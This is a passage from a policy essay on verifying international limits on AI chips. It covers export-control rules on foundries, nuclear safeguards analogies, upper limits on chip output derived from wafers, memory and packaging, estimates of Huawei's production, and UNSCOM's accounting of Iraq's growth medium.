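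- A packaging company on the bureau's approved list gives the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. If there is no HBM in the package, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, presumably because ordinary chips will have more transistors by then. Nobody has to count them. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the density of the process node:

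$$T = \sum_i \rho_i A_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the area of die *i* in square millimetres and $\rho_i$ is the number of transistors that its node can fit into one square millimetre. At 140 million per square millimetre, a round figure for a 5 nm process, the limit of 30 billion corresponds to about 214 mm² of silicon. A phone processor of 100 mm² comes to 14 billion and passes easily, while an H100 comes to 114 billion. (It really has 80 billion, because no designer fills a whole die at the maximum density.)

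Adding up the dies in a package also solves the problem that AMD's MI300X posed for anyone looking at wafers. Each of its computing dies comes to about 16 billion transistors, no more than a phone chip, but the eight in the finished package come to about 129 billion. Calculating that total requires knowing what goes into the package, so the bureau relies on packaging companies as well as foundries.

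The limit also covers chips that are not AI accelerators, such as Apple's M3 Max, a 2023 laptop processor with 92 billion transistors. Apple can still order such chips because it is on the bureau's first list of 33 approved designers, along with Nvidia, AMD and most other large Western chip companies. Another 24 companies are on the list of approved packagers.

Designers in Taiwan and allied countries could at first count as authorised without being on the list if they gave the foundry information to pass on to the bureau. The information includes a vetting form that asks, for example, whether the final destination is a freight forwarder and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. Each quarter, the foundry reports the designer, the product names and the quantities sold. Since 13 April 2026, such a designer can be authorised only for the 180 days after it applies for approval.

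The rule is still in force, and amendments described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) made it stricter from 19 November 2026. If a designer or its ultimate parent is in China or one of a long list of other countries, the attestations about transistors no longer help, and the designer itself generally has to be approved or authorised. This closed a workaround suggested in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which was for Chinese designers, who can't be approved, to have approved packagers from outside China provide the attestations.

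The new version also requires a licence for any restricted data-centre chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the chip is going. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers in Israel can't count as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. TSMC put several shipments on hold while it checked whether they complied, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. The Tom's Hardware article describes the presumption about 16 and 14 nm chips as new, but the presumption dates from January 2025, and the new version changes who can overcome it.

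The American experience supports the argument against wafer counts. To learn what foundries were making and for whom, the bureau asked for process nodes, die areas, package contents, product names and customer information. It didn't ask for wafer totals. The rule still relies heavily on trust, because the foundry is the bureau's main source of information. CSIS also doubted whether the bureau had the capacity to enforce both this rule and a companion rule on AI chip exports, which the government has since dropped.

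### Nuclear accounting never stood alone either

Defenders of wafer counting can reply that the argument sets an unfair standard. A nuclear material balance can't show everything a plant is doing either, and the IAEA has never relied on the balance alone.

A state has to tell the agency each nuclear plant's layout, the form and flow of its material, and the points where the operator measures that material. Inspectors compare this design information with the building from the construction stage until the plant is dismantled, a process the agency calls design information verification. The agency also draws up an essential equipment list for each plant, covering the equipment, systems and structures it needs for its declared operation. If something on the list changes, the plant may have gained a new capability, and if the operator removes or disables enough of the listed items, the plant can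 no longer run.

Neptunium and americium are the closest parallel to reassignment. Used reactor fuel contains both, and either could in principle be used in a nuclear explosive. But the IAEA's statute doesn't count them as special fissionable material, so the normal accounts leave them out. Most of the neptunium and americium entering a reprocessing plant ends up in the waste. An operator could adjust the chemistry to recover neptunium separately, giving the plant a second material for weapons, without affecting the plutonium balance.

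In 1999, the agency's board approved a scheme to deal with this, which states join voluntarily. One of its methods is flowsheet verification. The flowsheet shows which substances go where in the chemical process. Inspectors check that the plant follows the declared version, partly by taking samples. This lets them confirm that it isn't separating neptunium or americium without accounting for every gram of either element.

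A fab could have equivalents of all three methods. Its design information would include the floor plan, the machines and the nodes they can produce. Its essential equipment list might name the lithography machines, the mask store and the test stations. Its flowsheet would be the route and mask set for each declared product, and inspectors could check a sample of batches against it.

Baker outlined some of these measures in an appendix on verifying accounts of AI chips, which is explicitly an illustration and not a policy recommendation. Inspectors could detect a fab under-reporting its output by putting instruments on its machines or power supply, checking whether it had bought more materials than it declared, and monitoring everything that left the site. They could also search for hidden machines and use design information verification to look for secret rooms. They would check samples of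 finished chips for the features that an agreement required. Baker considered checking instead that the chipmaking machines built in those features, but thought that this might be harder, more disruptive and a greater threat to secrets. Baker counted at least five layers of defence against hidden AI chips and three against tampering.

These layers would do less against reassignment than you would expect from the numbers. Instruments that measure how much a machine produces don't show which chip it is producing. Phone processors and accelerators made on the same node use nearly the same materials, so the fab's purchases would look normal. Baker uses design information verification only to check the building, though in a nuclear plant it also covers the process. Baker's scheme also has no step for checking whether a wafer declared as something else holds AI chips. This gap would be fairly easy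 to fill, since an instrument on a lithography machine could also read the identifier of each mask the machine loads.

Arms inspectors have had to tell two similar products apart at a factory's exit before. A 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, including the SS-20, but a Soviet factory at Votkinsk went on making the SS-25, a permitted missile that resembled it. American inspectors lived beside the factory and could X-ray part of a missile canister as it left. Counting the canisters would not have shown which missile was inside. Inspectors at a fab's exit would face a similar task, but they would have to recognise far more than two products.

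The reply therefore refutes the view that nuclear inspectors just subtract one number from another, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of account are equally informative. Even without design information, a plutonium balance shows roughly how much of the declared plutonium is still in place, and the other methods cover the ways a plant could evade the balance. A wafer balance without design information shows only how many wafers there are. For four of the five rules in the table, the extra methods would provide most or all of the evidence, and the count would mainly confirm that inspectors had a complete list of wafers to sample from.

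Fabs also change more often than nuclear plants do. A reprocessing plant may follow one flowsheet for decades. TSMC says it made nearly 12,000 different products for more than 500 customers in 2024. Many of these are made at older nodes, but even a fab that made only a few dozen advanced products would regularly add new ones, and inspectors would have to check each new product.

### What fabs and customers would have to disclose

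The information that would make wafer counts useful is also what the chip industry most wants to keep secret.

| Information | What a competitor could learn from it | How inspectors could limit the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts by product and customer | Sales plans and launch dates, months in advance | Report in broad classes, open the details for a sample |
| Mask register | When new designs arrive and how often a customer corrects them | Use code numbers in place of product names |
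| Design files | How to copy the chip | Examine on site, or compare images behind an information barrier |
| Routes and yields | How the fab's process works and what it costs | Check the order of key steps only |
| Owners and buyers of each customer | Business relationships | Have a separate office examine them |

Disclosure on this scale has some precedents. The American rule obliges foundries to report designers, products and quantities to a government every quarter. Nuclear operators also have commercial secrets, and the standard safeguards agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors can examine it but not take it away. Operators of centrifuge plants guard their technology particularly closely. In the early 1980s, the countries that owned or were developing such plants agreed that inspectors could enter the halls at about two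 hours' notice, mostly along agreed routes, to look for changes in the pipework. This lets inspectors check how the plant is set up without studying how a centrifuge works.

Another nuclear practice could reduce the exposure at fabs. At some nuclear plants, operators file data about their material in what the IAEA calls a mailbox before they know whether an inspection will follow, and they can't alter it afterwards. A fab could file the product code of each batch in the same way, but encrypted. Inspectors would then arrive at short notice and choose some pods at random, and the fab would reveal only the declarations for those pods. If the invented fab had reassigned a tenth of its wafers, about 240 of its 2,400 pods would hold the wrong product. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would need to open about 30 pods to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these, and the other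 2,370 declarations would stay encrypted.

This works because a violation involving a tenth of the wafers is large. To detect a smaller one, inspectors would have to open more pods and learn more secrets. The method also assumes that inspectors can tell what is on a wafer from an image or by comparing it with a trusted reference. It can't detect production for barred customers, because a wafer that TSMC made for Sophgo looks exactly like one that it made for Huawei.

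A more serious limitation of the American precedent is that it couldn't work for an agreement with China as a member. Foundries and designers report to the United States because they could lose access to American technology if they refused, and most of the companies on the approved list are American or from friendly countries. Companies headquartered in China can't apply because, the bureau says, they might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. Under an agreement that included China, Chinese companies would have to disclose as much as American ones, and China would presumably want its own inspectors, or international ones, to see the American records. Apple and Nvidia might let an American official read their production plans but object strongly to a Chinese official doing so.

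Contracts are a smaller obstacle. National law would override a clause that forbids a foundry from analysing a design file, as it normally does with commercial contracts. Designers would then probably demand that the analysis be done behind an information barrier. That would be enough for most rules on products, since an inspector needs to know only whether a chip exceeds a limit, not how it works.

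Military chips would be the hardest to inspect. The bureau's approved designers include BAE Systems, Raytheon, L3Harris and Boeing, all of which make weapons or military electronics. No government would let a rival's inspectors photograph the processor for a new radar, even at low resolution, and each side would ask to keep some wafers sealed. If the parties agreed, inspectors would know only how many sealed wafers there were, so the parties could limit the exemption only by capping that number.

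## The argument that wafer counts still limit how many advanced chips can exist

Every advanced die comes from a wafer, so a fab can't make more chips than its wafers have room for, even if its operator lies about the products and the customers. A pod of 25 wafers, for example, has room for about 1,575 dies the size of an H100's, so inspectors who aren't allowed to open a sealed pod of military wafers still know roughly the most it could hold. Counting wafers therefore limits how many accelerators reassignment could produce, even though it can't reveal the reassignment itself.

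### From wafers to a maximum number of chips

If *W* is the number of wafers, *d* the number of dies on each and *Y* the yield, the most chips that a fab can make is

$$N_{max} = W \times d \times Y$$

Multiplying the number of wafers by the dies per wafer and the yield gives an upper limit on the number of chips only if none of these factors is underestimated. An inspector who doesn't know the yield has to assume that every die works, and one who doesn't know the die size has to assume the smallest die usable in an accelerator. As inspectors learn more about yield and die size, they can lower the limit.

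Suppose a country's declared fabs start 2 million wafers a year, 1.2 million of them at an advanced node. The fabs use 60% of the advanced wafers for accelerators with a single H100-sized die, at a yield of 60%. The agreement covers accelerator dies of 400 mm² or larger. The formula for dies per wafer gives 143 dies of 400 mm² or 63 of the H100's size.

| Information that inspectors have | Calculation | Most accelerators in a year |
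|---|---|---|
| Total wafers | 2.0 million × 143 | 286 million |
| Plus the node | 1.2 million × 143 | 172 million |
| Plus the die size | 1.2 million × 63 | 75.6 million |
| Plus the yield | 75.6 million × 0.6 | 45.4 million |
| Plus the product mix | 45.4 million × 0.6 | 27.2 million |

If inspectors know the product mix, the limit equals the true output. But they then have most of the information that critics of wafer counts say they need, and the figure of 27.2 million is only as reliable as the declared mix. An inspector who suspects reassignment has to use 45.4 million. Even that figure depends on the operator reporting yield honestly, because an operator who reports 50% and achieves 60% can leave a sixth of its good dies unreported.

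### How much of TSMC's N3 goes to AI

The limit set by wafer counts is closest to the true number of AI chips when a node makes little else, and TSMC's N3 is heading that way. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that AI products will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving their accelerators to N3, and TSMC can't expand quickly because it has run out of cleanroom space.

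SemiAnalysis puts AI's share of N3 wafers at 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If an inspector treated every N3 wafer as an AI wafer, the limit would be about 1.67 times the true AI output in 2026 and 1.16 times in 2027. The ratios would be higher for accelerators alone, because SemiAnalysis's AI share also includes network chips and the general-purpose processors that sit beside the accelerators.

In the hypothetical country, with 1.2 million advanced wafers, 63 dies on each and a yield of 60%, the two shares give these results:

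| AI share of wafers | AI chips made | Upper limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27.2 million | 45.4 million | 18.1 million |
| 86% | 39.0 million | 45.4 million | 6.4 million |

Even with a limit within 16% of the true number, the gap is about 6 million chips, more than sixty times the 100,000 accelerators that an agreement might treat as the amount that matters. The gap has shrunk only because fewer phone wafers are left to reassign, not because inspectors know more.

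The hypothetical overstates how many accelerators a wafer can produce, at least for the newest chips. Chiam and colleagues expect smartphones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. They calculate that if phone sales fell and TSMC gave a quarter of those wafers, about 109,000, to AI, it could make about 700,000 more Rubins, Nvidia's 2026 accelerator, or about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. That is 6.4 Rubins per wafer, compared with 38 accelerators per wafer in the hypothetical. A Rubin contains two large computing dies, which alone would reduce the 38 to 19. The rest of the difference may come from lower yields and from the other N3 chips that a Rubin system needs. An inspector who assumed 38 Rubins per wafer would calculate a limit of 4.1 million from the reassigned wafers, nearly six times too high.

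Inspectors could partly check the phone share from outside the fab by looking at phone sales. At 640 dies per wafer and a yield of 94%, 437,000 wafers would provide about 263 million phone processors. If a quarter of the wafers had secretly gone to AI chips, about 66 million processors would be missing from the market, which is enough to notice. If 1% had, the missing 2.6 million would be smaller than the error in any sales estimate, but that 1% of wafers would still provide about 28,000 Rubins at SemiAnalysis's rate.

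### Memory and packaging

Besides a processor die, most accelerators need HBM and a place on an advanced packaging line. TSMC's main packaging process, called CoWoS, mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a piece of silicon, so TSMC states its packaging capacity in wafers too. Each input sets its own limit, and the lowest one governs:

$$N_{max} = \min\left(\frac{W d Y}{k},\ \frac{H}{h},\ P q\right)$$

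Here *k* is the number of processor dies per accelerator, *H* the supply of HBM stacks, *h* the number of stacks per accelerator, *P* the number of packaging wafers, and *q* the number of accelerators that fit on each packaging wafer.

Suppose the hypothetical country can get 60 million HBM stacks a year and its accelerators use five each, as the H100 does. That is enough memory for 12 million accelerators. If the country also has 600,000 packaging wafers with room for 25 accelerators on each, it can package 15 million. It has enough processor wafers for 45.4 million, but memory limits it to 12 million finished accelerators. Counting memory therefore lowers the limit by almost three quarters, and it doesn't require inspecting chip designs.

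IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) uses the same reasoning for a different purpose. IFP, the Institute for Progress, is an American think tank, and it wanted to know whether making Nvidia's H200 for China would leave fewer chips for American buyers. It found all three inputs scarce in 2026:

- TSMC's chief executive said demand for N3 wafers was three times capacity, which IFP expected to reach 140,000 to 200,000 wafer starts a month by the end of the year.
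- The three big HBM makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had sold their whole output for the year.
- Nvidia alone had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers, more than half of what TSMC planned to process.

Chiam and colleagues thought the packaging shortage was easing by March 2026 and that N3 wafers had become the main bottleneck. If so, counting wafers at TSMC comes close to measuring what limits the world's supply of accelerators. But packaging was the bottleneck a few years earlier, and in China it is memory, so an agreement that monitored only one input might miss the actual bottleneck.

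Using several limits also makes cheating harder. A state that wanted to exceed its declared output would have to falsify the accounts of processor fabs, memory fabs and packaging plants, which usually belong to different companies and are often in different countries.

The additional limits also have weaknesses. HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the ordinary memory in phones and computers, so a memory maker can switch wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But HBM takes about three times as many wafers per bit, so the freed wafers would meet only about a quarter of that demand. The memory maker would also need extra equipment to drill and stack the memory dies, which inspectors could look for.

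Packaging can move to companies other than TSMC, which has passed CoWoS work to firms such as ASE and Amkor, and Intel sells a competing process. Stockpiles are a problem for all three inputs, because a state can use processor dies or HBM that it bought years ago. The accounts would have to begin with an inventory, as a nuclear material balance does, and any initial stock that inspectors missed would make every later calculated limit on the number of chips too low.

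### What the proposals would monitor

The draft treaty mentioned earlier treats the wafer as one of several things to monitor. Its notes, on the If Anyone Builds It website, suggest monitoring HBM production, the fabrication of processor dies, packaging, testing, server assembly, and key inputs such as EUV lithography machines. They recommend stricter controls on chipmaking equipment than on chips, because chips are useful for only a few years, while a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry, leave, and go on producing chips for many years. If monitoring proved infeasible, the notes say, the parties could ban all new AI chips, though inspectors would still have to check that fabs were not making them.

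*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would use fab monitoring mainly as a starting point. Inspectors would locate each AI chip once, either where its owner declared it or as it left the factory, and then keep it under observation. The report favours this over searching for secret data centres, partly because better distributed training methods will let many small sites train a model together.

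Two large studies from 2025 put even less weight on the factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three use the chips' own security features or devices attached to the chips, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. All six are meant to verify the use of thousands of chips over several months. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues also centre their scheme on chips, because a physical object is easier to control than data or algorithms. They think satellites and spies can show only the broad outline of a rival's investment in computing.

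Devices attached to chips can't reveal chips that nobody has declared. Baker and colleagues list hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips as a separate problem, and here a production limit would help. If $N_{max}$ is the most accelerators that can exist and *K* is the number that inspectors have located, the number still hidden is at most

$$U = N_{max} - K$$

In the hypothetical country, inspectors who located all 39.0 million accelerators made in the second year would still have to allow for up to 6.4 million more. To reduce *U* to 100,000 using the wafer account, they would have to verify what the fabs printed on all but about 2,600 of the 1.2 million wafers.

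### Huawei's output, estimated from outside

China is a good test of the method because analysts have tried to estimate how many Ascend accelerators Huawei makes without being able to inspect a fab. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes many of the processor dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, another SemiAnalysis report, conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

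Huawei's Ascend chips take about eight months from wafer start to completion, compared with three months at TSMC for similar nodes, according to JP Morgan figures in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Chips finished in 2026 therefore started as wafers between about May 2025 and April 2026. At 45,000 wafers a month, those twelve months total 540,000 wafers.

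The research institute Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two processor dies of about 665 mm² each. A wafer holds about 80 of these dies, enough for 40 chips. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of the 137 mm² dies made for a Huawei phone work. At the same defect density, about 18% of the Ascend dies would work. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that, according to industry sources who spoke to CSIS, packaging then destroys about a quarter of the 910Cs. Each 910C also needs eight HBM stacks, and Patel and colleagues expected China's largest memory maker, CXMT, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026.

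| Information used | Most Ascend 910Cs in 2026 |
|---|---|
| SMIC's wafers and the die size | 21.6 million |
| Plus a yield of 18% | 3.8 million |
| Plus packaging losses of 25% | 2.9 million |
| Plus a supply of Chinese HBM only | about 250,000 |

The wafer limit is more than eighty times the final figure. At TSMC, where most N3 wafers go to AI and yields are better, the two numbers would be much closer.

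Published estimates of Huawei's real output vary widely. The lowest for 2025 comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of US export controls at the Commerce Department. He gave it at a congressional hearing, according to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* relies on unnamed people who described Huawei's plans. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes press reports of an estimate that White House officials used when they decided to allow H200 sales. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI calculated their estimates from the supply of parts.

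| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, in Zafar | at most 200,000 chips | none given |
| Huawei's plans, in Gulf News | up to 1 million dies | 1.6 million dies |
| Patel and colleagues, with Chinese HBM only in 2026 | 805,000 chips | 250,000–300,000 chips |
| Patel and colleagues, if HBM were unlimited | 1.175 million chips | over 5 million chips |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips |
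| White House officials, in the House Select Committee on China letter | none given | "a few million" 910Cs |

The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four, partly because they count different things. Kessler spoke of what China could produce, while the analysts included chips with processor dies from TSMC and memory from Korea. Gulf News counts dies, and since each 910C uses two, a million dies would make at most 500,000 910Cs. CSIS did the same conversion for the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through Sophgo. It started with 2 million dies, or 1 million pairs, and ended with about 750,000 chips after packaging losses.

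For 2026, the largest disagreement is about memory. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips include 750,000 of the new Ascend 950PR, which probably uses a slower memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 depend on HBM smuggled during the year. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. That is almost what Patel and colleagues expected, though the match is partly luck because the two figures are for different chips. The White House's "few million" would make sense if officials counted how many chips the processor dies allow and paid little attention to memory, but their method isn't public. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* contrasts that figure with Bloomberg's report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs.

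Die size and yield can shift an estimate just as far. For the Ascend 950, Huawei replaced the two 665 mm² dies with two of about 400 mm², probably because SMIC makes smaller dies more reliably. In Epoch AI's example, a wafer holds 143 of the smaller dies instead of 80 of the larger ones, and about 35% of them would work instead of 18%, so one wafer would provide about 25 chips before packaging instead of 7. Someone who knew SMIC's wafer starts exactly but hadn't heard about the redesign would underestimate chip output by a factor of more than three. The estimate is almost as sensitive to the yield assumption. If 80% of the phone dies worked instead of 70%, the estimated yield of the 665 mm² die would nearly double, to 34%.

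An exact accounting of wafers at SMIC would therefore have settled little of this argument, and much less than a count of HBM stacks would have. HBM stacks are hard to count from outside. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and calls the result highly speculative.

Even so, a rough upper limit is enough to tell whether China makes nearly as many AI chips as the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' (CFR) *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumed a high Huawei output of 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still found that Huawei's total computing power would be only about 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's. (CFR described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, though it is almost exactly what SemiAnalysis expected.) IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) put Chinese production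 at 1–4% of American production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. None of these methods can determine whether China has 100,000 more chips than it declared.

### Whether intelligence agencies could get within 5%

Two governments negotiating a limit would each need to estimate the other's total stock of chips. An optimistic guess is that intelligence agencies could easily estimate this to within 5%, which would be enough for a minimal agreement. The reasoning is that governments won't start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records will exist, and that each side would want to prove its own total during the negotiations.

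Sceptics point out that even public estimates of Huawei's output for a single year differ widely, and they doubt that agencies will do much better in the next few years. Either government might also refuse to trust records from the other's chipmakers, especially if it had little time to check them.

The 5% refers to a country's whole stock, which should be easier to estimate than one company's production. Suppose Huawei made a fifth of the AI chips in China, and a rival knew the rest exactly. If the rival's figure for Huawei was 25% too low, its total would be only 5% too low. If the figure was a quarter of the true number, as Kessler's may have been, the total would be 15% too low. Smuggled Nvidia chips would add to the error.

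The deeper the cut the parties want, the more accurate their count needs to be, because an error that hardly matters under a modest limit could defeat a strict one. If a country has a million accelerators and agrees to destroy 90% of them, it should have 100,000 left. If the other side failed to count another 50,000, the country would keep 150,000, or 50% more than agreed. After a 99% cut, the same error would leave it with 60,000 instead of 10,000.

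The optimists are probably right that records would make a large difference. Inspectors could use the operator's own figures for SMIC's wafer starts, yields and memory instead of guesses, and check a sample. But this supports the case for inspections, and the evidence so far gives little reason to expect 5% without them. US officials' estimates rose from at most 200,000 chips for 2025 to a few million for 2026, while SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity was growing by a third.

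### Where the limit could fail

An undeclared fab makes the limit false, not just looser. Patel and colleagues describe a growing network of fabs that they believe Huawei owns and operates, partly through shell companies. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, the fourth highest in the world. Patel and colleagues cite reports that these fabs could together produce more than SMIC. If so, inspectors who counted wafers only at SMIC would miss more than half the total. Analysts found the network without any right of inspection, which suggests that large fabs are hard to hide. But finding a fab does not reveal how many wafers it starts.

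Tracking sales of EUV machines wouldn't reveal every fab that can make advanced chips, because SMIC reached 7 nm without them. Patel and colleagues say that an older ASML model, the NXT:1980, can print such chips, and that export rules still allowed its sale to China in 2025.

Older nodes create a similar gap if inspectors count only wafers from the most advanced ones. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's N3P fits about 224 million. Two SMIC wafers could therefore carry roughly as much circuitry as one from TSMC. Inspectors could close this gap by counting every wafer and weighting it by the density of its node. The weighted total would set a looser limit on AI chips, since it would include many fabs that have never made one, but a state couldn't avoid it by moving to an older process.

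Stacking wouldn't get around the limit either. Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on another in its Ascend chips from 2030. A chip with two layers is more powerful, but it uses two dies and fails if either is bad.

Yields will improve, so a limit that uses this year's yield may be too low next year. Assuming that every die works avoids this, but it raises the limit by two thirds at a yield of 60%, and more than fivefold at the 18% in the SMIC example. A safe limit is therefore least useful where yields are lowest. Smaller dies are harder to allow for, because the number that can fit on a wafer has no natural maximum. The parties could avoid this problem by stating the limit as an area of silicon or an amount of computing power instead of a number of chips.

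The most damaging objection is that even a correct limit may be too high to act on. The limit proves compliance only if it is below the permitted number of accelerators. The parties could try to lower it by capping wafer starts, but the cap would have to leave enough wafers for other products. Phones alone need 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. At 63 dies per wafer and a yield of 60%, those wafers could hold about 16.5 million working accelerator dies, so the limit would still be that high if the parties banned AI chips completely but allowed the phone industry to continue.

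An HBM limit wouldn't have to allow for phones, which use other memory, so a ban on AI chips could cut HBM production close to zero. But a state under such a limit would have reason to design chips around slower memory, as Huawei seems to have done with the Ascend 950PR because HBM was scarce. Such a chip is best suited to the stage when a model reads the user's input, which depends less on fast memory. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for leading language models with modern training methods, so an HBM limit would still reduce what a cheat could achieve.

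Wafer limits are tightest at small fabs. A military fab that starts 100 advanced wafers a month can't make more than about 76,000 H100-sized dies a year, even if every die works. If 100,000 accelerators is the amount that matters, inspectors could count that fab's wafers and leave its chip designs secret. The same calculation gives a cap on sealed military wafers at large fabs of about 1,600 a year across all of a country's fabs.

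## How accounting for ordinary dual-use goods worked in Iraq and under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Most wafers end up in phones, cars and computers, so goods that hospitals and factories buy every day may be a better comparison than plutonium. Inspectors kept accounts of such goods in Iraq in the 1990s, and have done so under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997.

### Seventeen tonnes of growth medium

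After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created a team of inspectors, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), to check that Iraq did so. Iraq denied ever having had biological weapons and admitted only to a military research programme that had employed ten people and produced ten papers.

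UNSCOM doubted this partly because of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections, and a weapons plant would use far more. According to UNSCOM figures published in April 1995 (United Nations, 1995), an Iraqi state purchasing agency imported nearly 39 tonnes of medium in 1988. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes in storage, leaving some 17 tonnes unaccounted for.

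Iraq said the agency had been buying for hospitals and had ordered too much by mistake. But by Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the 1988 imports would have lasted them at least 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four to five years, in which time the hospitals would have used at most a tonne, less than 3% of the purchase.

The packaging was also wrong for hospitals. Medium spoils quickly once opened, so diagnostic laboratories normally buy it in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg, but these imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The imports left out the types that hospitals use most and included types suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept buying small packs through its own import office. UNSCOM also found evidence of more bulk purchases in 1989 and 1990, which made it hard to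 believe that the imports were a single mistake.

Iraq said that provincial hospitals had received the missing 17 tonnes of medium in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed it after the war, along with all the paperwork. By this account, regions without riots, such as Baghdad, had received none. Nobody had tried to replace the losses, although Iraq still had tonnes of the same medium in good condition. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

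The subtraction resembles the one used to calculate nuclear MUF, but the result was unusually convincing for two reasons. First, UNSCOM had independent evidence of Iraq's imports, because it got information on the purchases from Iraq's former suppliers (United Nations, 2003). Second, the excess was very large. Even if the hospitals had used twice as much as Iraq said, the imports would have lasted almost a century. If the agency had bought only 20% more than the hospitals needed, inspectors could hardly have distinguished the surplus from cautious ordering.

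UNSCOM had other evidence too. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a review in autumn 1994, which included an attempt to account for growth medium and equipment, strengthened suspicion of a factory called Al Hakam. Iraq said the factory made animal feed, but its design included costly air filters suited to work with infectious material. Iraq had also falsified the paperwork for a fermenter (a tank for growing microbes) that it installed there.

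### What Iraq admitted in 1995

On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for use in weapons, but denied having put any into bombs or missiles. It submitted a written declaration on 4 August. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records UNSCOM's strong suspicion that Iraq had adjusted its figures for agent production and growth medium consumption to account for the missing medium. An operator can balance this kind of account by inventing consumption as easily as by inventing waste.

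Three days after Iraq submitted the declaration, Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Iraq then withdrew the declaration and on 17 August admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It eventually declared at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould.

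The medium account had correctly pointed to a weapons programme, though it couldn't show how much agent Iraq had made or where it was. UNSCOM's other accounts had been too favourable to Iraq. In June 1995, it had told the Security Council that most of the work on missiles and chemical weapons was complete. The August documents revealed a much larger programme for the nerve agent VX than Iraq had declared. Iraq had also claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles in 1991 instead of the actual 83, to hide its own production of missile engines.

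### From "unaccounted for" to "still there"

Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, on an oral order that nobody could date exactly. UNSCOM could never confirm the quantities. Its report, in the United Nations' *Letter Dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), gave no balance for biological weapons because there was "no firm basis for either side" of it.

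By then, less of the medium was unaccounted for, because Iraq could attribute much of what had been missing to weapons production. In 2003 the Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, put the amount still unverified at about 2,160 kg.

American officials nevertheless treated gaps in the accounts as evidence of existing weapons. In October 2002, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* stated as fact that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. That year's main intelligence estimate included a sentence on biological warfare (BW) that a later congressional report used as a section title, *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*. UNSCOM had left the amounts unresolved, but calling the material "stored" implied that it still existed.

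In February 2003, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres of anthrax but could have made 25,000, and had not verifiably accounted for a teaspoonful. To get from such figures to a present stock, an analyst would have to know every term in

$$S = P - U - D - L$$

Here *S* is the stock today, *P* the amount produced, *U* the amount used, *D* the amount destroyed and *L* the amount that has spoiled. Growth medium and fermenter capacity gave an upper limit on *P*, but Iraq had kept no reliable record of *D*, so the stock of anthrax could have been anything from zero to 25,000 litres. Treating the whole amount as a threat meant assuming that none of it had been destroyed or had spoiled. Any growth medium left over from 1988 would also have been about ten years past its guarantee.

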